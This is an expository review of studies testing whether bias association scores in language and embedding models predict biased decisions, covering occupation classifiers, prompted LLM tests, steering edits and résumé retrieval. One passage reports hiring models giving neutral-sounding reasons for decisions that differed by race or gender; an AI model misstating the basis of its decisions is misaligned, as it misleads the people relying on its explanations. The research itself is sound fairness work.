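The table shows the results for predicting occupations from biographies. The bias columns give the correlation, across occupations, between women's share of an occupation and the gap in recall between women and men. Orgad and colleagues measured this correlation before and after retraining part of the system on the original data. They retrained only the final layer, which turns the vectors into predictions.

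| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies appeared to work best, but most of the bias returned once the final layer was retrained. The high compression had indicated that gender was still easy to extract from the vectors, whereas CEAT hardly differed between the systems. An internal measure can therefore reveal a risk that is not visible in current behaviour, which matters when another developer may adapt the model later.

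Compression also correlated more closely with behaviour than CEAT did. In coreference, it accounted for 82% of the variation in the F1 gap (R² = 0.821), compared with 25% for CEAT. In occupation prediction, the sufficiency gap reflects whether a predicted occupation is equally likely to be correct for women and men. Compression's R² with this gap was 0.202 before retraining and 0.567 afterwards.

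The R² of 82% is weaker evidence than it looks because the coreference systems form two clusters. The systems were trained on four kinds of data. Those trained on gender-swapped sentences had an average compression of about 1.5 and F1 gaps of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2 and gaps of about 7 points. Any measure that cleanly separates two clusters will have a high R², even if it cannot rank the systems within them.

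High compression is not evidence of a stereotype either. A biography that contains "she" states the person's gender, and encoding that information is not an error. In the occupation task, even a randomly initialized RoBERTa had a compression of 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the system trained on the original data. The coreference probe is closer to a test of stereotypes, because it must predict the stereotypical gender of an occupation while the pronouns are hidden. This may be one reason the correlations are stronger in that task.

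A follow-up, *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), measured compression for the same kinds of occupation systems on sentences from WinoBias instead of biographies. The R² with the sufficiency gap fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and the correlations with the other measures of bias also disappeared. Compression therefore describes a model's vectors for a particular set of texts, and it predicted behaviour only when those texts came from the task. This makes it much less useful in practice, because someone who has the task's data can usually test the system directly. It may still help when the texts are labelled with people's genders but not with correct answers.

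Measures of behaviour depend on the test data too. Orgad and Belinkov tested an occupation classifier on the original biographies and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and the precision gap was 0.71 on the original set, but −0.80 or −0.89 on the balanced sets, depending on how they were balanced.

For example, suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 2% of other women and 1% of other men as nurses. The test set has 5,000 women and 5,000 men in other occupations.

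| Nurses in the test set | Precision for women | Precision for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 810 / 910 = 0.89 | 80 / 130 = 0.62 | +0.27 |
| 100 women, 100 men | 90 / 190 = 0.47 | 80 / 130 = 0.62 | −0.14 |

The classifier treats every biography as before, but the precision gap changes sign because precision depends on how many real nurses are in each group. A bias score that correlated positively with the precision gap on one of these test sets could correlate negatively on the other. The recall gap is 10 percentage points in favour of women on both sets, so it avoids this problem. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and several measures of behaviour.

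## Associations and decisions in large language models

Researchers cannot run WEAT on many of the strongest current language models, because the companies behind them give no access to the internal vectors. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) distinguishes model-level measures, which use a model's vectors or word probabilities, from output-level measures, which use only its answers. Many recent studies work at the output level. They help show whether associations in general lead to biased treatment, but they do not test cosine scores, because a model's answers also reflect later training that discourages offensive output.

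### Word associations and job assignments

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, elicit associations by prompt. They give a model a list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and ask it to write one label after each word. The score is

bias = share of label a's words that fit the stereotype + share of label b's words that fit it − 1

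and runs from −1 to 1. In one reply, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were scientific or technical. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes and found biased associations for 19. Yet GPT-4 seemed almost unbiased in direct tests. On questions that gave too little information for an answer, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. On 70 yes-or-no decisions reported in the study's supplement, it said yes for 88.9% of people with White-sounding names and 88.5% of people with Black-sounding names. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast for seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in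 word association they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

The word association score is a poor measure of how strong an association is because the model must choose a label for every word. A model that gives the stereotypical label a slightly higher probability each time, and always outputs the more probable label, scores 1, the same as a model that gives it a much higher probability. The score also depends on the labels' other meanings. In one round of tests, GPT-4 scored 0.998 when it sorted pleasant and unpleasant words between "black" and "white", but −0.003 when the labels were family names typical of Black and white people. "Black" and "white" have many uses unrelated to people, so the first score may partly reflect ordinary lexical association.

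For decisions, Bai and colleagues had the model write short profiles of two people and then assign them to two roles. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. Hiring showed the strongest racial bias of all the decisions, even though the profiles used names and GPT-4's association score for names was close to zero in that round. The model also wrote the profiles itself, so they could differ in more than the group signal. In a matched test, the two inputs would be identical except for that signal.

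To link associations with decisions, Bai and colleagues put both tasks into one prompt and fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. The coefficient for association was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.753 to 1.219. This means that for each additional unit of association, the odds of a discriminatory decision were e^0.986 = 2.68 times as high. Bai and colleagues instead describe it as an increase of about 2.68 in the chance of such a decision. If the probability of a discriminatory decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1, because the odds would rise from 1 to 1 to 2.68 to 1.

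This is a clear relationship, but the design may have produced part of it. When GPT-4 makes the decision, its own word pairings are already in the conversation, and it may continue the pattern. Giving the two tasks in separate conversations would remove this influence. Bai and colleagues combined them to pair each association score with a decision from the same run. They acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the association test in content, which may make the decisions less realistic.

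The same study includes a rare comparison with cosines. Because GPT-4's vectors were unavailable, Bai and colleagues calculated WEAT scores from two of OpenAI's separate embedding models. These scores correlated with GPT-4's word associations at 0.36 across prompts and at 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. They also predicted GPT-4's decisions, but less well than its own word associations did. A cosine in one model cannot cause a decision in another, so the agreement probably reflects similar training text. For Llama 3 8B, an open model whose own vectors were available, WEAT scores and prompted word associations agreed on average but not prompt by prompt, and the word associations again predicted decisions better.

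### Chilean surnames and matched profiles

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) measured associations and decisions separately and found almost no carry-over from associations to decisions. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly tied to social class. Earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents had found that high-status surnames form a distinct cluster and are concentrated in elite neighbourhoods.

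The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare names are a control, because elite surnames are often uncommon too. Without the rare names, a model's response to unfamiliar names could be mistaken for a response to status.

Abdullah X measured associations by asking each model to distribute 100 probability points over possible backgrounds for a person with a given surname, once for university prestige and once for type of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points given to high-status backgrounds. It comes from the model's stated judgments, not from cosine similarity or any other measurement of its vectors.

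The decisions came from matched tests. Abdullah X generated 192 applicant profiles for university admission, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and each model scored it with an elite surname, a common surname and no name. With smaller sets of prompts, this made 1,032 responses from each of eight models, or 8,256 in total. The table shows the differences between surnames, where a positive number favours the elite ones.

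| Model | Association, elite − common | Association, elite − rare | Decision score, elite − common (95% interval) | Decision difference in standard deviations | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 61.85 | −0.010 (−0.349 to 0.323) | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 49.85 | 0.052 (−0.375 to 0.526) | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | 43.25 | −0.068 (−0.656 to 0.443) | −0.002 | Yes |
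| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | 45.35 | −1.365 (−4.057 to 1.120) | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 39.25 | 0.536 (−0.891 to 1.927) | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | 8.75 | −0.026 (−0.057 to 0.005) | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 10.50 | 0.146 (0.010 to 0.286) | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | 7.85 | −1.266 (−6.901 to 4.443) | −0.034 | No |

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common surnames, and all eight gave them more than rare surnames. The association is therefore not explained by elite surnames being unusual.

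The last column reports an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference cannot establish this, because the data may be too few to detect one. Here, differences smaller than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction count as too small to matter, so the data must rule out both a true difference of +0.10 or more and one of −0.10 or less. With the usual 5% level for each, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10.

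Suppose the estimated difference is 0.02. If the standard error is 0.03, the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, and the groups count as equivalent. If the standard error is 0.08, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.15, and the result is inconclusive. Groups can count as equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. For example, an estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.07, which excludes zero but stays within the margin.

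Five models passed. The two GPT models failed because their intervals were too wide, though neither showed a detectable advantage for elite names. Llama 4 Maverick showed a small but nominally significant advantage for elite names, close to the margin.

An advantage as large as the margin, 0.10 standard deviations, is not negligible in a competitive selection. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of one group get in, 11.9% of the group with that advantage get in, almost a fifth more. The estimates for the five equivalent models were much smaller, between −0.021 and 0.031.

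Across the eight models, the association and decision differences had a correlation of 0.201 (p = 0.633). Eight models can settle very little about a correlation. The usual interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which turns r into atanh(r), a quantity with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3):

atanh(0.201) ± 1.96 / √5 = 0.204 ± 0.877

Converting the limits back gives an interval from −0.59 to 0.79. The true relationship could be strongly positive, absent or moderately negative. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 on either side would take roughly 100 models.

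The correlation also depends on the units. Abdullah X correlated raw score differences, but the models used very different scales. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 missed the scores expected from the evidence by about 58 points on average, although they ranked the profiles fairly well. With the standardized differences in the table, the correlation is about −0.19. Across the study's 80 combinations of a model with a pair of elite and common surnames, the correlation was 0.065.

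The results for individual models are stronger evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash's association scores were 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its decision scores differed by 0.01 points. This shows that a strong association need not affect a decision, regardless of the correlation across models.

Names affected scores in at least one model, Qwen 3.7 Max. It scored profiles with a surname lower than profiles without one, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. This was a reaction to the presence of a name rather than a preference for elites.

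The models also differed in how readily they inferred status when they could decline. Four always declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred it for every elite surname and for none of the others, but its decisions still showed no gap.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only one set of prompts, run once. Abdullah X had planned repeated runs, an English-language version and a comparison of two providers of the same model, but cancelled them because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

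### The same measure before and after prompting

Other researchers have found a much closer link. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that earlier studies may have missed it by using different kinds of measure for associations and behaviour. They measured both with WinoBias, the set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. An occupation's selection bias is how often the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male, minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female. If a model picks "carpenter" in 70% of sentences with "he" and 40% of those with "she", the selection bias is +30 percentage points.

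Sivakumar and colleagues first measured this from the probabilities a model gave to the two occupations as next words. They then asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, with or without a few worked examples. In each of four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher across 40 occupations. On a question-answering benchmark, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

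Both measurements record which occupation the model takes a pronoun to refer to, in the same sentences, so the "association" is already the behaviour it is supposed to predict. The high correlations show that the pattern persisted when the form of the question changed, but not that a separate test of word associations, or cosine similarity, would have predicted the answers.

The size of the bias can still change a great deal. In Llama 3 70B, average selection bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the model received the multiple-choice prompt, but the correlation was still 0.94. Sivakumar and colleagues also reversed the pattern, to a correlation of −0.62, by telling Llama 3 8B in the prompt that all stereotypically male workers were women and all stereotypically female workers were men.

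### Reducing the association first

These correlations don't show that associations cause decisions. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested for a causal link more directly by reducing the association and then measuring the decisions. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" with two possible answers, "women" and "men". The association gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, after rescaling them to add up to 1. Like the measure in *Bias after Prompting*, it uses output probabilities rather than cosines.

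They retrained three open models with an objective that has four parts:

- lower the probability of the stereotypical answer;
- raise the probability of the other answer;
- penalize the squared difference between the two;
- penalize changes in the model's predictions on neutral text.

The third part prevents overcorrection. Without it, a standard method drove Gemma 2 to give the counter-stereotypical answer a probability of practically 1.

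Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and retrained models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk from personal records. The table shows the equalized odds gap, which measures how much error rates differ between women and men.

| Model | Association gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
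| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Eight of the nine gaps shrank. Counting two other fairness measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. When Arzaghi and colleagues instead kept the models fixed and trained a simple classifier on the models' vectors, 24 of 27 improved. The improvement is fairly consistent but small. The association gap fell by 85% to 93%, while the employment and income gaps fell by only 4% to 11%. Most of the disparity evidently came from something other than these associations, most likely the records used for fine-tuning. The credit data set is small, and its results are erratic.

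The published sign tests give p = 0.019 for equalized odds, the one-sided probability of at least eight improvements in nine if each result were a coin toss. But the nine results come from three models and three data sets, so they are not independent. The retraining also changed the whole model, and a control model retrained the same amount on unrelated questions would show whether the smaller association caused the improvements. Arzaghi and colleagues write that they have not established a direct or monotonic relationship between association measures and fairness.

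### Intervening on internal directions

Researchers with access to a model's vectors can test for a cause more precisely by changing the vectors along only one direction than by retraining the model. This test complements projection, which measures how much information about a group a vector carries along a direction but not whether the model uses that information.

Suppose a model represents job applicants by two numbers, one for gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and one for qualifications. A man and a woman with equal qualifications are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), so projection on the first axis reveals their gender. If the model scores applicants by qualifications alone, both score 2, and setting the gender number to zero changes neither score. If it also adds 0.3 times the gender number, the man scores 2.3 and the woman 1.7, and setting the gender number to zero makes both scores 2. The projections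 are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires changing the gender number and checking whether the scores change.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this idea to hiring. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed only the names, and asked whether to interview the candidate. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the gaps in interview rates between races and genders were minimal. When they kept the warnings but added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, both in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet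 and in open models.

The association tests would suggest the opposite result. In the 2017 WEAT results, African American names were closer to unpleasant words, and Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 steered Black candidates towards lower-status jobs. An association score therefore may not even predict the direction of a hiring bias.

In the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal vectors while the models were reading the résumés. They did this at every layer, in four steps:

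1. Average the model's vectors over texts about each of two groups, such as Black and White people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to unit length. This is the direction u.
3. Project both averages on u and take the midpoint, b.
4. Shift every new vector v along u until its projection equals b.

The last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

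If the two group averages have projections of 3 and 1, b is 2. A vector with a projection of 3.4 moves back by 1.4 along u, and its components at right angles to u stay the same. Setting the projection to zero worked badly in some models. Gemma 3, for example, stopped giving valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from any value it normally produced.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% in two models and by 1% to 3.7% in Gemma 3. Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from short artificial texts, so fitting to the test cannot fully explain the result on real résumés. The edit also worked on anonymous résumés that mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown.

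This is good evidence that the models' decisions depended on information along these directions. In static embeddings, by contrast, Gonen and Goldberg found that much of the gender information survived the removal of one direction. Information that remains readable elsewhere may not matter if the decision does not use it. But the experiment does not show that a larger projection means a larger bias. The models could presumably tell Black from White names in the simple tests too, yet hardly used the difference. Equally large edits along unrelated directions would help show how specific the effect is.

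An edit can also have side effects on other groups. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, removed bias directions from ten open models with up to seven billion parameters. They computed each direction much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had, but from pairs of phrases like "He is" and "She is". Removing one bias, or reducing it by other methods, often increased another or made the model less coherent. Their benchmark compares the probabilities of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, so it measures changes in associations. The effect of those changes on decisions is unknown.

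### Stereotypes in the reasoning text

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for associations there too. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, gave five small open models questions about 11 kinds of bias and used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether each piece of reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 in every case. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

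Rajwal and colleagues conclude that biased answers do not always come with biased reasoning, but the low correlations support this only weakly. They counted every wrong answer as biased, including those that went against the stereotype or wrongly declined to choose. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables also cannot reach 1 when one is more common than the other. If 10% of the reasoning is biased and 30% of the answers are wrong, the correlation cannot exceed 0.51, even if every piece of biased reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

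Their intervention is more informative. Inserting biased reasoning into the prompt made the models' answers worse, and inserting unbiased reasoning generally improved them, so the reasoning text can influence the answer. But it is not a reliable record of what the model used to reach that answer. Karvonen and Marks found that models in their hiring tests gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that differed by race or gender.

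### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much evidence the model has. In half of the WinoBias sentences, grammar and meaning determine which occupation the pronoun refers to, while in the other half it could be either. The table gives the average selection bias that Sivakumar and colleagues measured for each kind of sentence. It omits their fourth model, Mistral 7B, because its published multiple-choice figures are identical to those for Llama 3 8B, probably by mistake.

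| Model | Ambiguous: next-word → multiple-choice | Clear: next-word → multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% → 48.7% | 27.7% → 7.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4% → 17.1% | 5.6% → 2.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7% → 45.4% | 19.2% → 11.0% |

With the multiple-choice prompt, the bias was four to seven times as large in the ambiguous sentences as in the unambiguous ones. A stereotype has the most influence when nothing else determines the answer. The Chilean profiles contained four kinds of relevant evidence, so a surname could have little effect on the decision. In the job assignments of Bai and colleagues, the model had to divide two roles between two people, and the profiles might offer no good reason to prefer either arrangement.

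The bias a study finds also depends on whether the model rates candidates or chooses between them. If a model rates two candidates at 7.01 and 7.00, the ratings differ by only 0.01, but the same candidate may win every forced choice. Abdullah X used ratings, and Bai and colleagues used choices. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, the bias shrank. GPT-4 approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. The same model can therefore treat people differently depending on whether a system uses it to score applicants separately or to pick a winner.

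Safety training can suppress a decision, an association or both. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, models refused about 20% of the decision prompts, most often those about guilt or weapons, so some of the most sensitive decisions are missing from the results. Word association can also be affected. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) applies the same word association test to 15 stereotypes, with and without the model reasoning in writing before it answers.

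| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, but for Claude only a setting changed. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the unpleasant associations of "cause", so it seems not to weaken associations in general. More likely, it gives some models a chance to recognize a stereotype and apply their safety training. Whatever the reason, a prompted association is not a fixed property of a model, and a score measured without reasoning may be weak evidence about the decisions the same model makes with reasoning.

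Finally, the studies measure correlation across different things. The correlation of 0.94 is across occupations within one model, and those occupations range from strongly male to strongly female. The correlation of 0.201 is across models whose decisions hardly differed by surname, so there was almost no variation for associations to predict. A set of models with large and varied decision gaps would be a fairer test, but it would have to include strongly biased models.

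Even a perfect association test would miss biases that a model develops after the test. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, report that models can develop new social biases through their own exploration. For instance, if a hiring system happens to have good results with the first few people it picks from one group, it may keep choosing from that group and learn little about the others.

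## Systems that decide by similarity

Many search and matching programs rank documents by cosine similarity to a query and show the user the top of the list. Similarity is the decision rule in these programs, whereas most of the systems discussed so far have another step between the vectors and the outcome, such as a trained classifier or a prompted model. This is the strongest objection to separating bias scores from biased treatment. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) imagined a search for doctoral students that worked this way, and employers now use embeddings to shortlist applicants. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the experiments in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* on interviews with companies that use language models in hiring.

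### From a query to a shortlist

Retrieval by embeddings has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each document, such as a résumé, into one vector.
2. The same model turns the query, such as a job description, into a vector.
3. The program calculates the cosine between the query and every document.
4. It sorts the documents. A document's rank is 1 plus the number of documents with a higher cosine.
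5. It keeps those above a cut-off, which may be a fixed cosine or a fixed number of places.

Suppose two copies of a résumé differ only in the name, and their unit vectors are d₁ and d₂. If q is the unit vector of the job description, the gap between their scores is

cos(q, d₁) − cos(q, d₂) = q · (d₁ − d₂)

When a program scores applicants by the cosine similarity between each résumé and the job description, a difference between two cosines is a difference between two applicants' scores. This difference is a WEAT word score with the job description as the target word and the two résumés in place of "he" and "she".

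A difference in similarity scores does not necessarily change who gets selected. If the cut-off is 0.710 and changing the name on a résumé lowers its score from 0.712 to 0.709, the applicant is no longer selected. A fall from 0.80 to 0.78 is almost seven times as large, but the applicant is still selected. The table extends the example to five résumés.

| | Original name | Every score falls by 0.003 | Only the best score falls, by 0.02 |
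|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé 1 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.780 |
| Résumé 2 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| Résumé 3 | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| Résumé 4 | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.690 |
| Résumé 5 | 0.650 | 0.647 | 0.650 |
| Average fall | – | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Selected | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last column has the larger average gap but no selection gap. In the middle column, the selection rate falls to two-thirds of its original level. American employment guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, although five résumés would be far too few to apply the rule. When the number of places is fixed, the cut-off also depends on the other applicants, and a lower score matters only if someone else gets the last place as a result.

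An audit method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup therefore measures separately how much a candidate's score changes, how much their rank changes, and whether they cross the cut-off. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, tested it on 100 synthetic candidates, five jobs and nine demographic changes to the résumés. Score changes and shortlist retention stayed within tolerance for all nine, but the results for rank stability were borderline.

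### Résumés under 120 names

The best-known test of selection by cosine is the résumé study by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used three embedding models built on the open language model Mistral 7B: E5-mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They compared 554 real résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executives to schoolteachers. When the résumés had no names, their cosine with job descriptions was on average 0.044 higher within the same occupation than across occupations, so the ranking reflected relevant experience.

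They then put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams. The main experiment used 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and every résumé appeared under each name. For each job description, the program selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosines. They used a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, to check whether the selected résumés were evenly divided between the groups. Each comparison had 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. Another 40 names, all White, were used in a second test of race with different name frequencies.

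| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black, White names more frequent | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| White and Black, names matched for frequency | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
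| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

The percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. The figure of 85.1% means that White names had a significant advantage in 23 of the 27 tests, however small the advantage was. (The 8.6% and 6.3% in the same row can't be exact, because neither corresponds to a whole number of tests.)

The first two rows show opposite results for race, and the difference between them is how common the names are. In the first, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of White to Black Americans. In the second, Wilson and Caliskan used White names about as frequent as the Black men's names, and most of the significant results favoured Black applicants.

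Word frequency can produce a WEAT score that doesn't reflect what writers think of a group. In a ranking, its effect is more than a measurement error, because applicants can lose places for having rare names, and a name's rarity is not evidence of how well someone would do the job. The row for matched names tests whether the models respond to race when frequency is equal, while the row for the first set tests what happens if Black applicants' names are also much rarer. It is uncertain how well the first set represents real applicants, because a population 5.5 times as large may have a greater variety of names instead of using each name 5.5 times as often.

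Name frequency does not fully explain the results. The study describes the Black women's names as about as frequent as the Black men's, but in its published list the median is about 0.5 million occurrences for the women's names and 1.8 million for the men's. The women's names still did better in two-thirds of the tests, despite being rarer. If rarity lowers a résumé's rank, this gap also put Black applicants at a disadvantage in the matched comparison, but they still won more often than they lost.

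The appendix also compares average cosines, which differed significantly by race in only four of the nine occupations, whereas selection differed in more than nine out of ten tests. An average includes résumés far from the cut-off, where a name doesn't change the outcome. The chi-square test exaggerates certainty because it treats selections as independent, although the same 40 names per group recur for every job description. A few unusual names could therefore produce a significant result.

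### Other models, and other small changes

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the selection test with four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, using 1,700 résumés, 154 job postings and 100 first names for each of the same four groups. All the models selected the groups unevenly in some cases, but they favoured different groups. In the top 10% of résumés, White women were the largest group 48% of the time with Cohere's model, more often than any other group. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group 73% of the time and White women 5%.

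How often the test found a difference depended on the sample size. On average, 3.7% of individual job postings had a significantly uneven selection. When Seshadri and colleagues pooled the postings for each occupation, as Wilson and Caliskan had done, the figure rose to 30.7%. They attribute the increase mainly to the test's sensitivity, since a larger sample makes a smaller imbalance significant.

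They therefore proposed a second measure, exclusion, which is the share of the original top n résumés that fall out of the top n after a change of name:

exclusion = résumés in the top n that drop below rank n / n

Exclusion averaged 46% for the top five. That is a large effect on individual applicants, but it does not establish discrimination against a group. A résumé in the top five can only stay or drop out, so even random changes in score will produce exclusions. Seshadri and colleagues checked this by replacing a name with another from the same demographic group and of similar frequency, by swapping ten characters to imitate typing errors, and by replacing line breaks with spaces. These changes sometimes had effects as large as changing race or gender. A matched test of a ranking system therefore needs a control that replaces each name with another from the same group.

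### Grammatical gender in current embedding models

In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open embedding models for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. They created 4,019 artificial profiles and gave 669 of them a second version that differed only in gendered wording, such as "développeur" and "développeuse" in French. For each of 200 project descriptions, they ranked both versions of a profile against the same competitors.

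They set aside measures based on scores because a recruiter sees a list, not the cosines. Top-10 overlap is the share of cases in which both twins reached the first ten places, counting only cases in which at least one did. Average shift is the mean number of places between the twins. Direction runs from −1, if every shift favours the masculine version, to 1, if every shift favours the feminine one. The table shows five of the models.

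| Model | Overlap: English | Overlap: French | Direction: English | Direction: French | Shift: English | Shift: French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.41 | 525 |
| Arctic Embed (m) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 162 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, l) | 1.00 | 0.74 | −0.27 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 114 |
| PPLX Embed (0.6B) | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.17 | 122 |
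| Qwen3 Embedding (0.6B) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | −0.22 | 0.46 | 106 |

In English, almost every shift in E5 (base) favoured the masculine version of a profile, and almost every shift in Qwen3 favoured the feminine one. No profile entered or left the top ten, although the direction of the shifts alone would make both models look strongly biased. In French, E5 (base) kept both versions of a profile in the top ten in only a fifth of cases. A large average shift can also be harmless, because most of the movement happens far down the list. In Spanish, the smallest Arctic model moved profiles by 100 places on average but had a perfect top-ten overlap. Jouanneau and colleagues warn that this model, trained mainly on English, may be insensitive to Spanish grammar.

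The English result is consistent with the résumé studies, since these twins differ in a few pronouns and have no contrasting names. English embeddings can still contain gender information. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports that a simple model could predict applicants' gender almost perfectly from OpenAI embeddings of their application documents, although the researchers had left out the explicit gender field. That information affects a cosine ranking only to the extent that it changes each document's similarity to the query.

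### When word lists do predict retrieval

Most of the tests on trained systems found weak correlations between association scores and behaviour. The correlations are much higher for retrieval without further training. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied two versions of CLIP and one of BLIP-2, models that place images and text in the same space. In one experiment, they took 1,000 photographs of faces from each of six groups, such as Black women and White men. They calculated the association score by comparing each photograph's cosine similarity to 25 very positive words with its similarity to 25 very negative words, all in neutral sentences. They then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to each photograph, out of about 20,000, and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for the words in them.

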